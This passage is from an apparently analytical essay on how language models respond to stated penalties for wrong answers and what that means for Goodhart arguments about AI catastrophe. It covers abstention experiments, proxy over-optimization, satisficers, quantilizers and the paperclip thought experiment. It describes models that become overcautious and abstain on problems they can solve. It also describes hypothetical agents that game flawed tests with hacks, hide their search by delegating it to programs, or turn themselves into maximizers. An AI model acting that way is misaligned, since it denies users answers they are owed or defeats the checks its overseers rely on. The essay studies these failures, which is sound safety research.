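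Neither Wang and colleagues nor Mohamadi and colleagues told the models what confidence threshold a penalty implied. Wang and colleagues told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, but this made almost no difference. Stating a threshold doesn't reliably help either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that raising the stated threshold barely changed how often open models abstained.

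The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which frontier models did refuse more often as the penalty grew, though they did not maximize their expected score. They made better choices when the prompt presented the decision alone or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Some models may therefore be able to work out the right decision but fail to do so while also solving the problem.

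The paper also cites work by Kim and Jung in which an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. A tester who added both a penalty and an instruction to abstain could easily mistake a response to the instruction for a response to the stakes.

### Training with different penalties

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness does not penalize errors, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues replaced this reward with the scoring rule from their prompts, in a method they call *Reinforced Hesitation*. They trained several copies of the same model, each with its own fixed penalty for errors.

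One set of copies came from Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and was trained on problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. The table shows how each copy did on 2,538 other problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Penalty in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
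| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

The penalty for errors clearly affected what the models learned. The copy trained at a penalty of 10 made about a quarter as many errors as the copy trained at 0, but it also gave far fewer right answers. Compared with the copy trained at 5, its abstention rate was 21.4 percentage points higher and its rate of right answers was 19.0 points lower. If the only difference was that it withheld answers the other copy gave, about 88 percent of those answers were right. That is just below the 91 percent needed to justify answering at a penalty of 10, so withholding them was the better choice.

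Other steps fit the rule less well. The copy trained at a penalty of 2 withheld more answers than the copy trained at 1, and by the same calculation about 90 percent of those extra answers were right. Answering at a penalty of 2 requires only 67 percent confidence, so that copy was too cautious.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who always tell the truth or always lie. With no penalty, it answered nearly everything and was wrong about 15 percent of the time. At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, fewer than 2 percent of its responses were wrong, and it abstained on 5 to 10 percent of easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of hard ones. At a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

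*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) helps explain this collapse. It trained another small model on grade-school math, starting from an accuracy of 70 percent. At that accuracy, answering everything breaks even at a penalty of 2.34. With a penalty 25 percent higher, the model still answered 94 percent of the time, because its accuracy rose past the 75 percent needed to break even within 40 training steps. With a penalty four times the original break-even level, the model needed 90 percent accuracy but reached only 77 to 80 percent before training had discouraged it from answering at all. It then abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A high penalty in training can therefore teach a model to abstain in general rather than to answer only when it is likely enough to be right.

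### One model for every penalty

The copies trained at fixed penalties did not need to use the penalty in the prompt, because it never changed during their training. To test whether a single model could learn to adjust to different penalties, Mohamadi and colleagues trained one on MATH, drawing the penalty for each problem at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stating it in the prompt.

This model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 for the separately trained copies. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better than the model trained on all five.

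This can happen because, if a model ignores the stated penalty, its expected reward depends only on the average penalty, which is 3.6 points per error. Its best strategy is then to use one threshold, 78 percent, for every problem. To get a higher reward, it has to learn to adjust its caution to the stated penalty.

The incentive to learn to read the penalty was small. Mohamadi and colleagues scored each fixed-penalty copy at all five penalties. Using the best copy for each penalty would earn an average of 0.68 points per problem, and using the copy trained at a penalty of 2 for all five would earn 0.65. Reading the penalty therefore added only about 0.03 points per problem, a weak signal when the reward for a single attempt could range from 1 to −10.

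The small response suggests that the model mostly learned the average penalty during training, much as a length penalty can leave a network with a fixed price of computation. Mohamadi and colleagues regard training a fully responsive model as an unsolved optimization problem. Longer training or a wider range of penalties might work better. They note that the prompted version of a similar method, BCRL, also failed to adapt to the risk level stated in the prompt.

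Many rewards that include abstention use a fixed penalty for wrong answers. *TIAR* (2026) points out that one existing scheme, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50 percent, however difficult the problems are.

A developer could instead train a model to state accurate confidence and let a separate program apply the threshold, so that the system would respond to any penalty without retraining. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH, it did about as well as Reinforced Hesitation when errors carried no penalty. At a penalty of 10, it earned about 0.17 points per problem, compared with 0.35 for the copy trained at that penalty. The model stated high confidence in some wrong answers, and its confidence in many right ones was below the 91 percent threshold.

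### Errors with different costs

In the experiments so far, each penalty level applied equally to every question. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer. Language models compared the questions four at a time and chose the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. The researchers converted these choices into penalties ranging from 0.07 to 105 points, with a median of 2. A question about treating hand tremors has a penalty of 14.56, and one about the body symmetry of an obscure organism has 0.91. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the ranking by penalty agreed fairly well with human judgments (a correlation of 0.71).

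Half the questions have a definite answer. The others lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so the model should refuse them. A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point. Refusing an answerable question loses 2 points, because the user then has to get help elsewhere. This penalty, C, lowers the confidence needed to answer a question known to be answerable. If an error loses L points, the threshold is (L − C)/(1 + L). For a legal question about hearsay with L = 4.77, a model would need 83 percent confidence if refusing had no penalty, but only 48 percent when refusing loses 2 points.

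Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with thinking turned off or set to its lowest level. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 75 percent of answerable questions, the highest rate, while Gemini 3.6 Flash was right on 62 percent. But GPT-5.6 Sol also answered 38 percent of the questions it should have refused, compared with 8 percent for Gemini. Gemini had the best overall score, 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.73. When Lei and colleagues compared the two models across subjects, each seemed to answer about as readily when errors had serious consequences as when they had minor ones. However, the prompts did not describe these consequences, so the models would have had to infer them.

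The researchers then enabled thinking in four models. The table compares their results with and without it, using the highest of three thinking levels for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Model | Right on answerable questions | Answered when it should have refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3% → 76.6% | 21.5% → 37.5% | 0.699 → 0.732 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.8% → 75.9% | 14.4% → 31.6% | 0.727 → 0.729 |
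| Qwen3.7 Plus | 67.8% → 75.1% | 15.1% → 23.6% | 0.768 → 0.767 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% → 73.7% | 17.9% → 42.4% | 0.748 → 0.691 |

Thinking helped all four models find right answers, but it also made them more likely to answer questions that had no right answer. Only GPT-5.6 Luna's overall score clearly improved. Longer thinking is therefore a poor substitute for caution. A hospital that turned on thinking because errors are serious might get fewer wrong calculations, but it might also get confident answers more often when an order is missing information.

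Lei and colleagues told four models to assess the harm of a wrong answer before deciding whether to answer, with mixed results. This raised the overall score by 0.10 to 0.14 for two of the models and by 0.01 or less for the others. A simpler instruction, to answer only with sufficient information and confidence, raised all four scores by 0.07 to 0.13. For three of the models, it worked better than the prompt about harm.

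### Newer models

The two experiments that varied a stated penalty used older models. Most of the models in *Honesty over Accuracy* date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest in Wang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash, came out in December 2025. No published experiment seems to have repeated these tests on GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 or later models.

The newer models may behave differently, because some abstain often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36 to 49 percent of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63 percent. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average. Reluctance to abstain is therefore no longer universal, but these results don't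 show how the models respond to penalties. A model that already abstains on most questions may have little room to abstain more if the penalty rises.

### Why abstention is different from thinking time

The option to abstain limits how much further thinking can be worth. Suppose the dose checker has an answer with a probability p of being right, and can run a check that shows for certain whether it is. After the check, the model gives the answer if it is right and abstains if it is wrong, for an average of p points. Without the check, it can expect p − λ(1 − p) points from answering or 0 from abstaining, whichever is larger. The value of the check is the difference:

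min(p, λ(1 − p))

At 90 percent confidence, the check is worth 0.1 points at a penalty of 1 and 0.9 points at any penalty of 9 or more. Above 9, the model would abstain without the check, so the check's only benefit is the chance to give a right answer. If the model had to answer, learning the right answer would be worth 10.1 points at a penalty of 100, and more at higher penalties.

A priced reasoner that can abstain may even think less when the penalty for errors is larger. In the exponential-error example, suppose the chance of error starts at 50%, each step deducts 0.01 points, and the returns to thinking, k, are either 0.1 or 0.02. The table shows the best number of steps for a system that must answer and for one that can abstain.

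| Error penalty | k = 0.1, must answer | k = 0.1, may abstain | k = 0.02, must answer | k = 0.02, may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| 10 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 119.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 230.8 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 108.2 | 0 | 460.5 | 0 |

When k is 0.02 and the penalty is 10, a system that must answer loses about 1.2 points to thinking. That is more than the 1 point a right answer earns, so a system that can abstain does so immediately. The same effect lowered the best cutoff for Certainty-Guided Reasoning as the penalty rose.

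The question of thinking time is also hard to settle using models trained with Reinforced Hesitation. On the logic puzzles, a response that ran past 4,096 tokens received half the penalty for a wrong answer, so it lost 5 points when a wrong answer lost 10. Raising the error penalty during training therefore also made long attempts riskier. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions and found that the model gave time or effort as the reason in 59 percent of them, writing, for example, "This is taking too long". The prompt had also told the model to abstain if it couldn't find the answer within 4,000 tokens.

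The experiments with stated penalties are more promising. Most of the models hardly ever abstained, so the option to abstain probably had little effect on how long they thought. Wang and colleagues saved the response to every question at every penalty, and they tested two open models that produce reasoning traces. Counting the tokens in those traces would give a simple stakes test, with the same questions and wording at every penalty. Unchanged counts would be hard to interpret, however, because the models seem to have ignored the penalty when deciding whether to answer.

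## What the results mean for Goodhart arguments about catastrophe

A model that ignores the penalty for errors will make careless mistakes when errors are serious. But ignoring the stakes might help avoid catastrophe, because a system that doesn't search harder when more is at stake may be less likely to push a flawed goal to an extreme.

### The argument and the good-enough reply

The argument has three premises:

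1. People can't write down everything they want, so they give AI systems objectives that only approximate it.
2. A capable enough system optimizes its objective strongly.
3. The outcomes that score highest on an imperfect objective are terrible by the standards of the people who wrote it.

If all three are true, a capable enough system will bring about terrible outcomes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, defend a version of this argument that applies to fixed objectives concerned only with outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing such an objective with enough skill tends to end in catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe. They add that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount would avoid the catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

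According to the good-enough reply, the second premise is false because trained networks settle for a passable outcome instead of looking for the highest-scoring one. Maier, Maier and David (2025) partly support this reply in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that errors in approximation, estimation and optimization prevent training from ever producing a model that fully satisfies its objective. But they still accept the Goodhart argument. In their view, general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization because nobody can tell in advance how much more of it would make the remaining gap dangerous. Researchers at SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig, also consider it unsafe to maximize an imperfect objective. They try to design agents with limited goals rather than relying on ordinary training to produce them.

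A system can fall short of an objective without being moderate. For example, a dose checker that earns points for flagging errors might miss many real errors and still flag as many prescriptions as it can. The reply holds only if trained networks stop once a result is good enough, and still stop there when more is at stake.

The relevant stakes are those in the system's own objective. A checker whose objective is only its number of flags has more at stake only when more flags are available, even in a hospital ward, where the stakes for patients are high.

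### A toy case

In this hypothetical example, a program has a language model write candidate answers one at a time and scores each with a *proxy*, an imperfect measure of what users want. Each candidate costs c. The scores follow an exponential distribution with mean S, so high scores are rare but scores have no upper limit.

This is the used-car problem with no ceiling on quality. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies the same theory to language models. With exponential scores, the best priced rule accepts the first candidate that scores above S·ln(S/c). One candidate in S/c scores that high, so the program draws n = S/c candidates on average.

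To find the true value of the chosen answer, the example borrows a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This shifts the output away from what the model would ordinarily write, by a *divergence* of

ln n − (n − 1)/n

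They found that true value follows the form d(α − βd), where d is the square root of this divergence, α is how fast true value rises at first, and β is how strongly further optimization reduces it. The example sets α to 1, β to 0.3 and c to 1/43. A true value of 0 is the average for a single, unselected answer.

| Stakes (S) | Candidates, priced rule | Proxy score minus price, per unit of stakes | True value, priced rule | True value, fixed aspiration |
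|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 43 | 3.8 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 430 | 6.1 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 4,300 | 8.4 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

True value peaks at about 43 candidates. As the stakes rise from 1 to 100, the priced program keeps doing better by the proxy, even after subtracting the price of the extra candidates, but it loses two-fifths of its true value. The satisficer in the last column accepts the first candidate in the top 1 in 43, so it draws 43 on average whatever the stakes.

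The table treats both rules as best-of-n sampling, although they stop as soon as they find a high enough score. This makes them more selective, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) implies that such a rule needs only about half as many candidates to do equally well on the proxy. The stopping rule's divergence is ln n. If the same formula for true value applies, the peak moves to about 16 candidates, and the priced program's true value at stakes of 1, 10 and 100 is 0.81, 0.64 and 0.38. The decline is slightly steeper than in the table, but the pattern is the same.

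### What each test result would do to the reply

If a system prices its computation, the good-enough reply holds only while the stakes are low or computation is expensive. The program in the toy case looks moderate at stakes of 1, but it would draw 430 candidates if the stakes rose tenfold or the price per candidate fell tenfold. Someone who had tested it only at stakes of 1 might not expect this. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, a price limits how much of its capability a system applies, but the limit loosens as the stakes rise.

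With an expected-loss aspiration, higher stakes would loosen the restraint too, and expensive computation would not restore it.

A fixed standard of quality supports the reply much better, because the satisficer's restraint doesn't depend on the stakes. However, the satisficer also takes no more care when the stakes are high. The dose checker that stops when it is 95 percent sure is as likely to make a mistake on the ward as on the quiz. Missing something can cause a disaster, just as pursuing a bad goal too well can.

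The standard also has to be set at the right level. A satisficer that accepts only the top 1 in 4,300 candidates gets a true value of 0.50 on every task, however trivial. And if no honest answer meets the standard, the satisficer keeps looking. Suppose a programming agent stops only when its code passes every test, and one of the tests is wrong. The agent may search until it finds a hack that passes that test. Zhang and colleagues observed such prolonged searching in the tool-using agents they studied. When the agents found nothing useful, they often kept searching until they ran out of actions.

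With a price fixed in training, a model would also draw 43 candidates at any stakes stated in the prompt. But that limit would depend on a setting that developers can change. If they trained the next version with a tenth of the price, it would draw 430. They would have an ordinary commercial reason to lower the price if computation became cheaper or if longer thinking improved the model's results. It would be a mistake to assume that the old version's test results hold for the new one, even if the two were otherwise identical.

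The evidence on current models doesn't establish the kind of restraint the reply needs. Most models respond weakly to stated penalties and to a price on tool calls, which is evidence against a priced rule that uses the numbers in the prompt. But a price fixed in training or a fixed budget could explain these weak responses just as well as a fixed aspiration level could.

### Over-optimization in experiments

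The toy case assumes that too much selection by a proxy lowers true value. Gao and colleagues tested this with models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model (a network that scores answers) with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs and used those as proxies. True value, as measured by the large model, rose and then fell as they selected harder by the proxy. They worked out their formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the results well for samples of up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so it took more selection before true value began to fall.

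They suggest an explanation. If a proxy equals true value plus well-behaved random noise, selecting by it yields less true value than the proxy predicts, but stronger selection still helps. True value falls only if something else goes wrong. In their example, longer answers are better throughout a proxy's training data, so training makes the proxy score longer answers higher. Strong selection then picks answers much longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps.

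In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) later proved that, under common conditions, true value changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so a decline isn't inevitable for every proxy. They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons between answers and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some of these runs, true value rose and then fell, as in the toy case.

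Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger judge, with 70 billion parameters, and drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They asked how the best achievable result depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their theory, the gain in true value is at most roughly proportional to

√min(K, ln M)

where K is the divergence. More search raises K, but once K exceeds ln M, only more comparisons can raise the limit. Their experiments fitted the predicted dependence on M closely, although a formula with ln M instead of its square root did almost as well in some cases. If the limit were exactly proportional to √ln M, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, would raise it by only about 40 percent.

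Under a priced rule, higher stakes lead to more search without adding information about what people want. A program that draws ten times as many candidates still uses the same proxy, trained on the same comparisons.

None of these experiments comes close to a catastrophe. They measure the quality of written answers, and selecting too hard makes those answers worse. In the toy case, true value doesn't fall to zero until the program draws about 180,000 candidates, which requires stakes more than 4,000 times as high as those where true value peaks. Divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so drawing more of them is a weak way to optimize. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved a model much further from its starting point, although reinforcement learning needed more divergence to produce the same over-optimization.

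The formula implies an unlimited loss only if it is extrapolated to ever larger values of d. Gao and colleagues advise against relying on the formula for more capable systems, which might manipulate the proxy deliberately. Their own models were too weak to do this. The experiments therefore support the third premise well as a claim about declining quality, but much less as a claim about disaster.

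### More search or more checking

A system that thinks longer when more is at stake may be checking whether the best score so far is deserved, rather than searching more widely for high scores. The dose checker does this when it makes extra passes on the ward.

In the toy case, a little checking can offset the loss from much more search. Suppose the stakes rise from 1 to 10 and the program draws 430 candidates, but also examines high-scoring ones more carefully, which lowers β. True value stays at 0.83 if β falls from 0.3 to 0.28, and rises to 1.49 if β falls to 0.15. At stakes of 100, β has to fall to about 0.26 to prevent a loss. Longer thinking can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the system divides its time between searching and checking.

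*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested best-of-n sampling on grade-school math problems. With the ordinary method, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers, and so the amount of computation, grew. The paper then added *caution*, a correction based on the reinforcement learning principle of pessimism, which means assuming that an option is worse when there is little evidence about it. With caution, accuracy kept improving as the number of answers grew.

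Aouad and colleagues' theory supports the same conclusion. In their proofs, each answer's proxy score is its expected true value given the comparisons. Qualities that the comparisons provide no evidence about don't raise this score, so selecting harder for a high score can stop increasing true value but doesn't reduce it on average. Real proxy scores often differ from expected true value, especially for unusual answers.

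Khalaf and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, which they call *hedging*. Their method either limits the number of answers or chooses among them at random, favoring higher scores without always taking the highest. In one experiment, they made the proxy wrong only for the 5 percent of answers it scored highest. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, the best hedge gave about 10 percent more true value than always taking the top score. But finding the right amount of hedging required a sample of true scores. This partly answers Maier and colleagues, who say that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Developers can locate it where they can measure true value safely, for example on math problems, but they can't collect a sample of catastrophes to calibrate against.

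Whether a system checks also depends on its goal. If it treats the proxy as an estimate of what its users want, higher stakes give it a reason to make sure the estimate is right. If the proxy is itself the goal, the system has a reason to check only that the score will be high. A checker whose goal is to raise flags would make sure that the hospital's software counts each one, but not that the flagged prescription is wrong.

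The *UtilityBench* results showed that extra thinking doesn't automatically make models more careful. A stakes test could directly distinguish searching from checking by using a scoring program with a known flaw. For instance, the instructions for a programming task could include a requirement that the tests don't cover. If a larger penalty for failing the tests led the model to use its extra tokens to meet that requirement, the model would be checking. If it used them to write code that passes the tests but ignores the requirement, higher stakes would be making the Goodhart problem worse.

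### An agent that never finishes checking

An agent with a limited goal can still go to extremes to check that it has met the goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of one chapter of *Superintelligence*, explains this problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised in the book. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can always become a little more certain that there are ten, and nothing else has any value to it. It therefore has a reason to keep turning resources into equipment for checking.

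This agent acts like a priced reasoner whose price of computation is zero. With any positive price, it would eventually stop, possibly quite soon. In the exponential-error example, where k is 0.1 and c is 0.01, raising the stakes from 1 to a million increases the best number of steps only from 16.1 to 154. The result is less reassuring if the returns from checking diminish slowly. If the chance of error after t checks is 0.5/t, the best number of checks is √(0.5·S/c), which rises from about 7 to about 7,000 for the same increase in stakes.

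A price restrains the agent only if it reflects what other people lose. An agent that took over a power station to run its checks would have reason to save electricity only if its objective gave it another use for the power or gave weight to the people who needed it. A person who has counted ten paperclips stops because she has other things to do. An agent with several goals might stop for the same reason, but its other goals might have nothing to do with human welfare.

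Another reply is to give the goal a deadline. If only the number of paperclips at noon matters, checking after noon is worthless. The agent could still use many resources before noon, so this works best when the deadline is close.

A fixed aspiration level avoids the problem more directly. An agent that stops when it is 95 percent sure it has ten paperclips has no reason to count them again. It will be wrong up to one time in twenty, an error rate that is acceptable for making paperclips but too high for setting drug doses.

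### Satisficers that become maximizers

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) doubts that this restraint would last in an agent that can modify itself. His satisficer wants the expected number of paperclips to reach a certain level. If the level is nine, being 90 percent sure of having made ten is enough. But replacing the satisficer with an otherwise identical paperclip maximizer would not lower the expected number of paperclips. So if the satisficer hasn't reached its level, turning itself into a maximizer may be an easy way to get there.

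In an example from a commenter on Armstrong's post, Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and receive ten. As a satisficer, she knows she would take the nine, so her expected total is 8.5, below her target. As a maximizer, she would refuse the nine and receive ten, which would raise her expected total to nine. She can therefore meet her target by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

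Another commenter objected that the problem comes from setting the target on the expected number of paperclips. If Sally gets no benefit from paperclips beyond the ninth, she gains nothing by changing. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a limit on how much it can gain. That brings back Bostrom's problem, because the agent tries to make as certain as possible that it has nine.

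Armstrong's argument is weaker for a satisficer that expects to meet its target anyway, since it has no need to change, though it would still be willing to. An aspiration level on the expected number of paperclips rules out plans for which that number is too low and leaves the agent indifferent among the rest. It would accept a plan with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. The discussion of Armstrong's post also raised the possibility of a satisficer building a separate maximizer to gather resources, which could keep working after the satisficer had met its target.

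A version of this could happen with current language models even if they can't rewrite themselves. An agent might stop thinking after a few hundred tokens because it has written a short program that tries a million options and keeps the highest-scoring one. This agent would look very moderate in a stakes test that counted only tokens. Short reasoning is poor evidence of restraint if a system can delegate its search, so the test should also count the computation used by any programs the agent starts.

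### Designing the limit

If training doesn't reliably produce restraint, developers could try to build it in. One proposal is Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the need for it with a system told to win money on the stock market, which has no incentive to avoid causing a crash. A quantilizer takes a range of actions from a trusted source, such as the actions a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction, q.

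A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted source's actions, as ranked by the proxy. This limits how much the proxy can distort the choice, because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source. If the source would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent would cause one at most one time in 10,000.

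The program in the toy case is also a quantilizer, because accepting the first candidate above its threshold amounts to picking at random from the top fraction q of what the model might write. With a fixed aspiration, q stays at 1/43. With a priced rule, q is c/S, so it shrinks as the stakes rise. If one answer in a million is disastrous, the priced program's chance of choosing one could be as high as 43 in a million at stakes of 1 and 0.43 percent at stakes of 100. The actual risk may be far lower, since disastrous answers may get low scores. But the upper limit on the risk rises a hundredfold while average true value falls by only two-fifths, so a test of average quality could miss most of the danger.

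The guarantee depends on the trusted source. If harmful actions are common among its high-scoring ones, a quantilizer will often choose them. If only one action in a billion would solve a problem, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent will almost never find it. Lowering q would improve the odds but weaken the guarantee, and users would have the strongest reason to lower it on the problems that matter most to them, which is how the priced program fails.

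Aspiration-based agents do not rank actions by a score. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) introduces a series of posts from the SatisfIA project on agents whose goals are constraints. In the simplest case, which the series covers in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, the agent has to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. If one plan yields 8 paperclips, another yields 12, and the target is 9, the agent can choose the second plan with a probability of one in four. Unlike Simon's satisficer, which would accept 12 paperclips as more than enough, this agent treats 12 as too many.

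The algorithm passes targets forward in time and is guaranteed to meet the overall target if that is possible. This removes Sally's reason to rewrite herself. She needs an average of nine paperclips and will get eight if she loses the toss, so her target after a win becomes ten, and she refuses the nine. If her overall target had been 8.5, her target after a win would have been nine and she would have accepted the nine, because she holds out for more only when her original target requires it.

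An agent can meet a target in a harmful way, for example by making exactly nine paperclips and damaging a great deal in the process. But there are usually many ways to meet a target, so the agent can choose a safe one, using some general measure of safety such as low side effects. That measure is also a proxy, and an agent that always picks the plan with the best safety score is maximizing again. The score may diverge from safety, just as the number of flags diverges from correct prescriptions.
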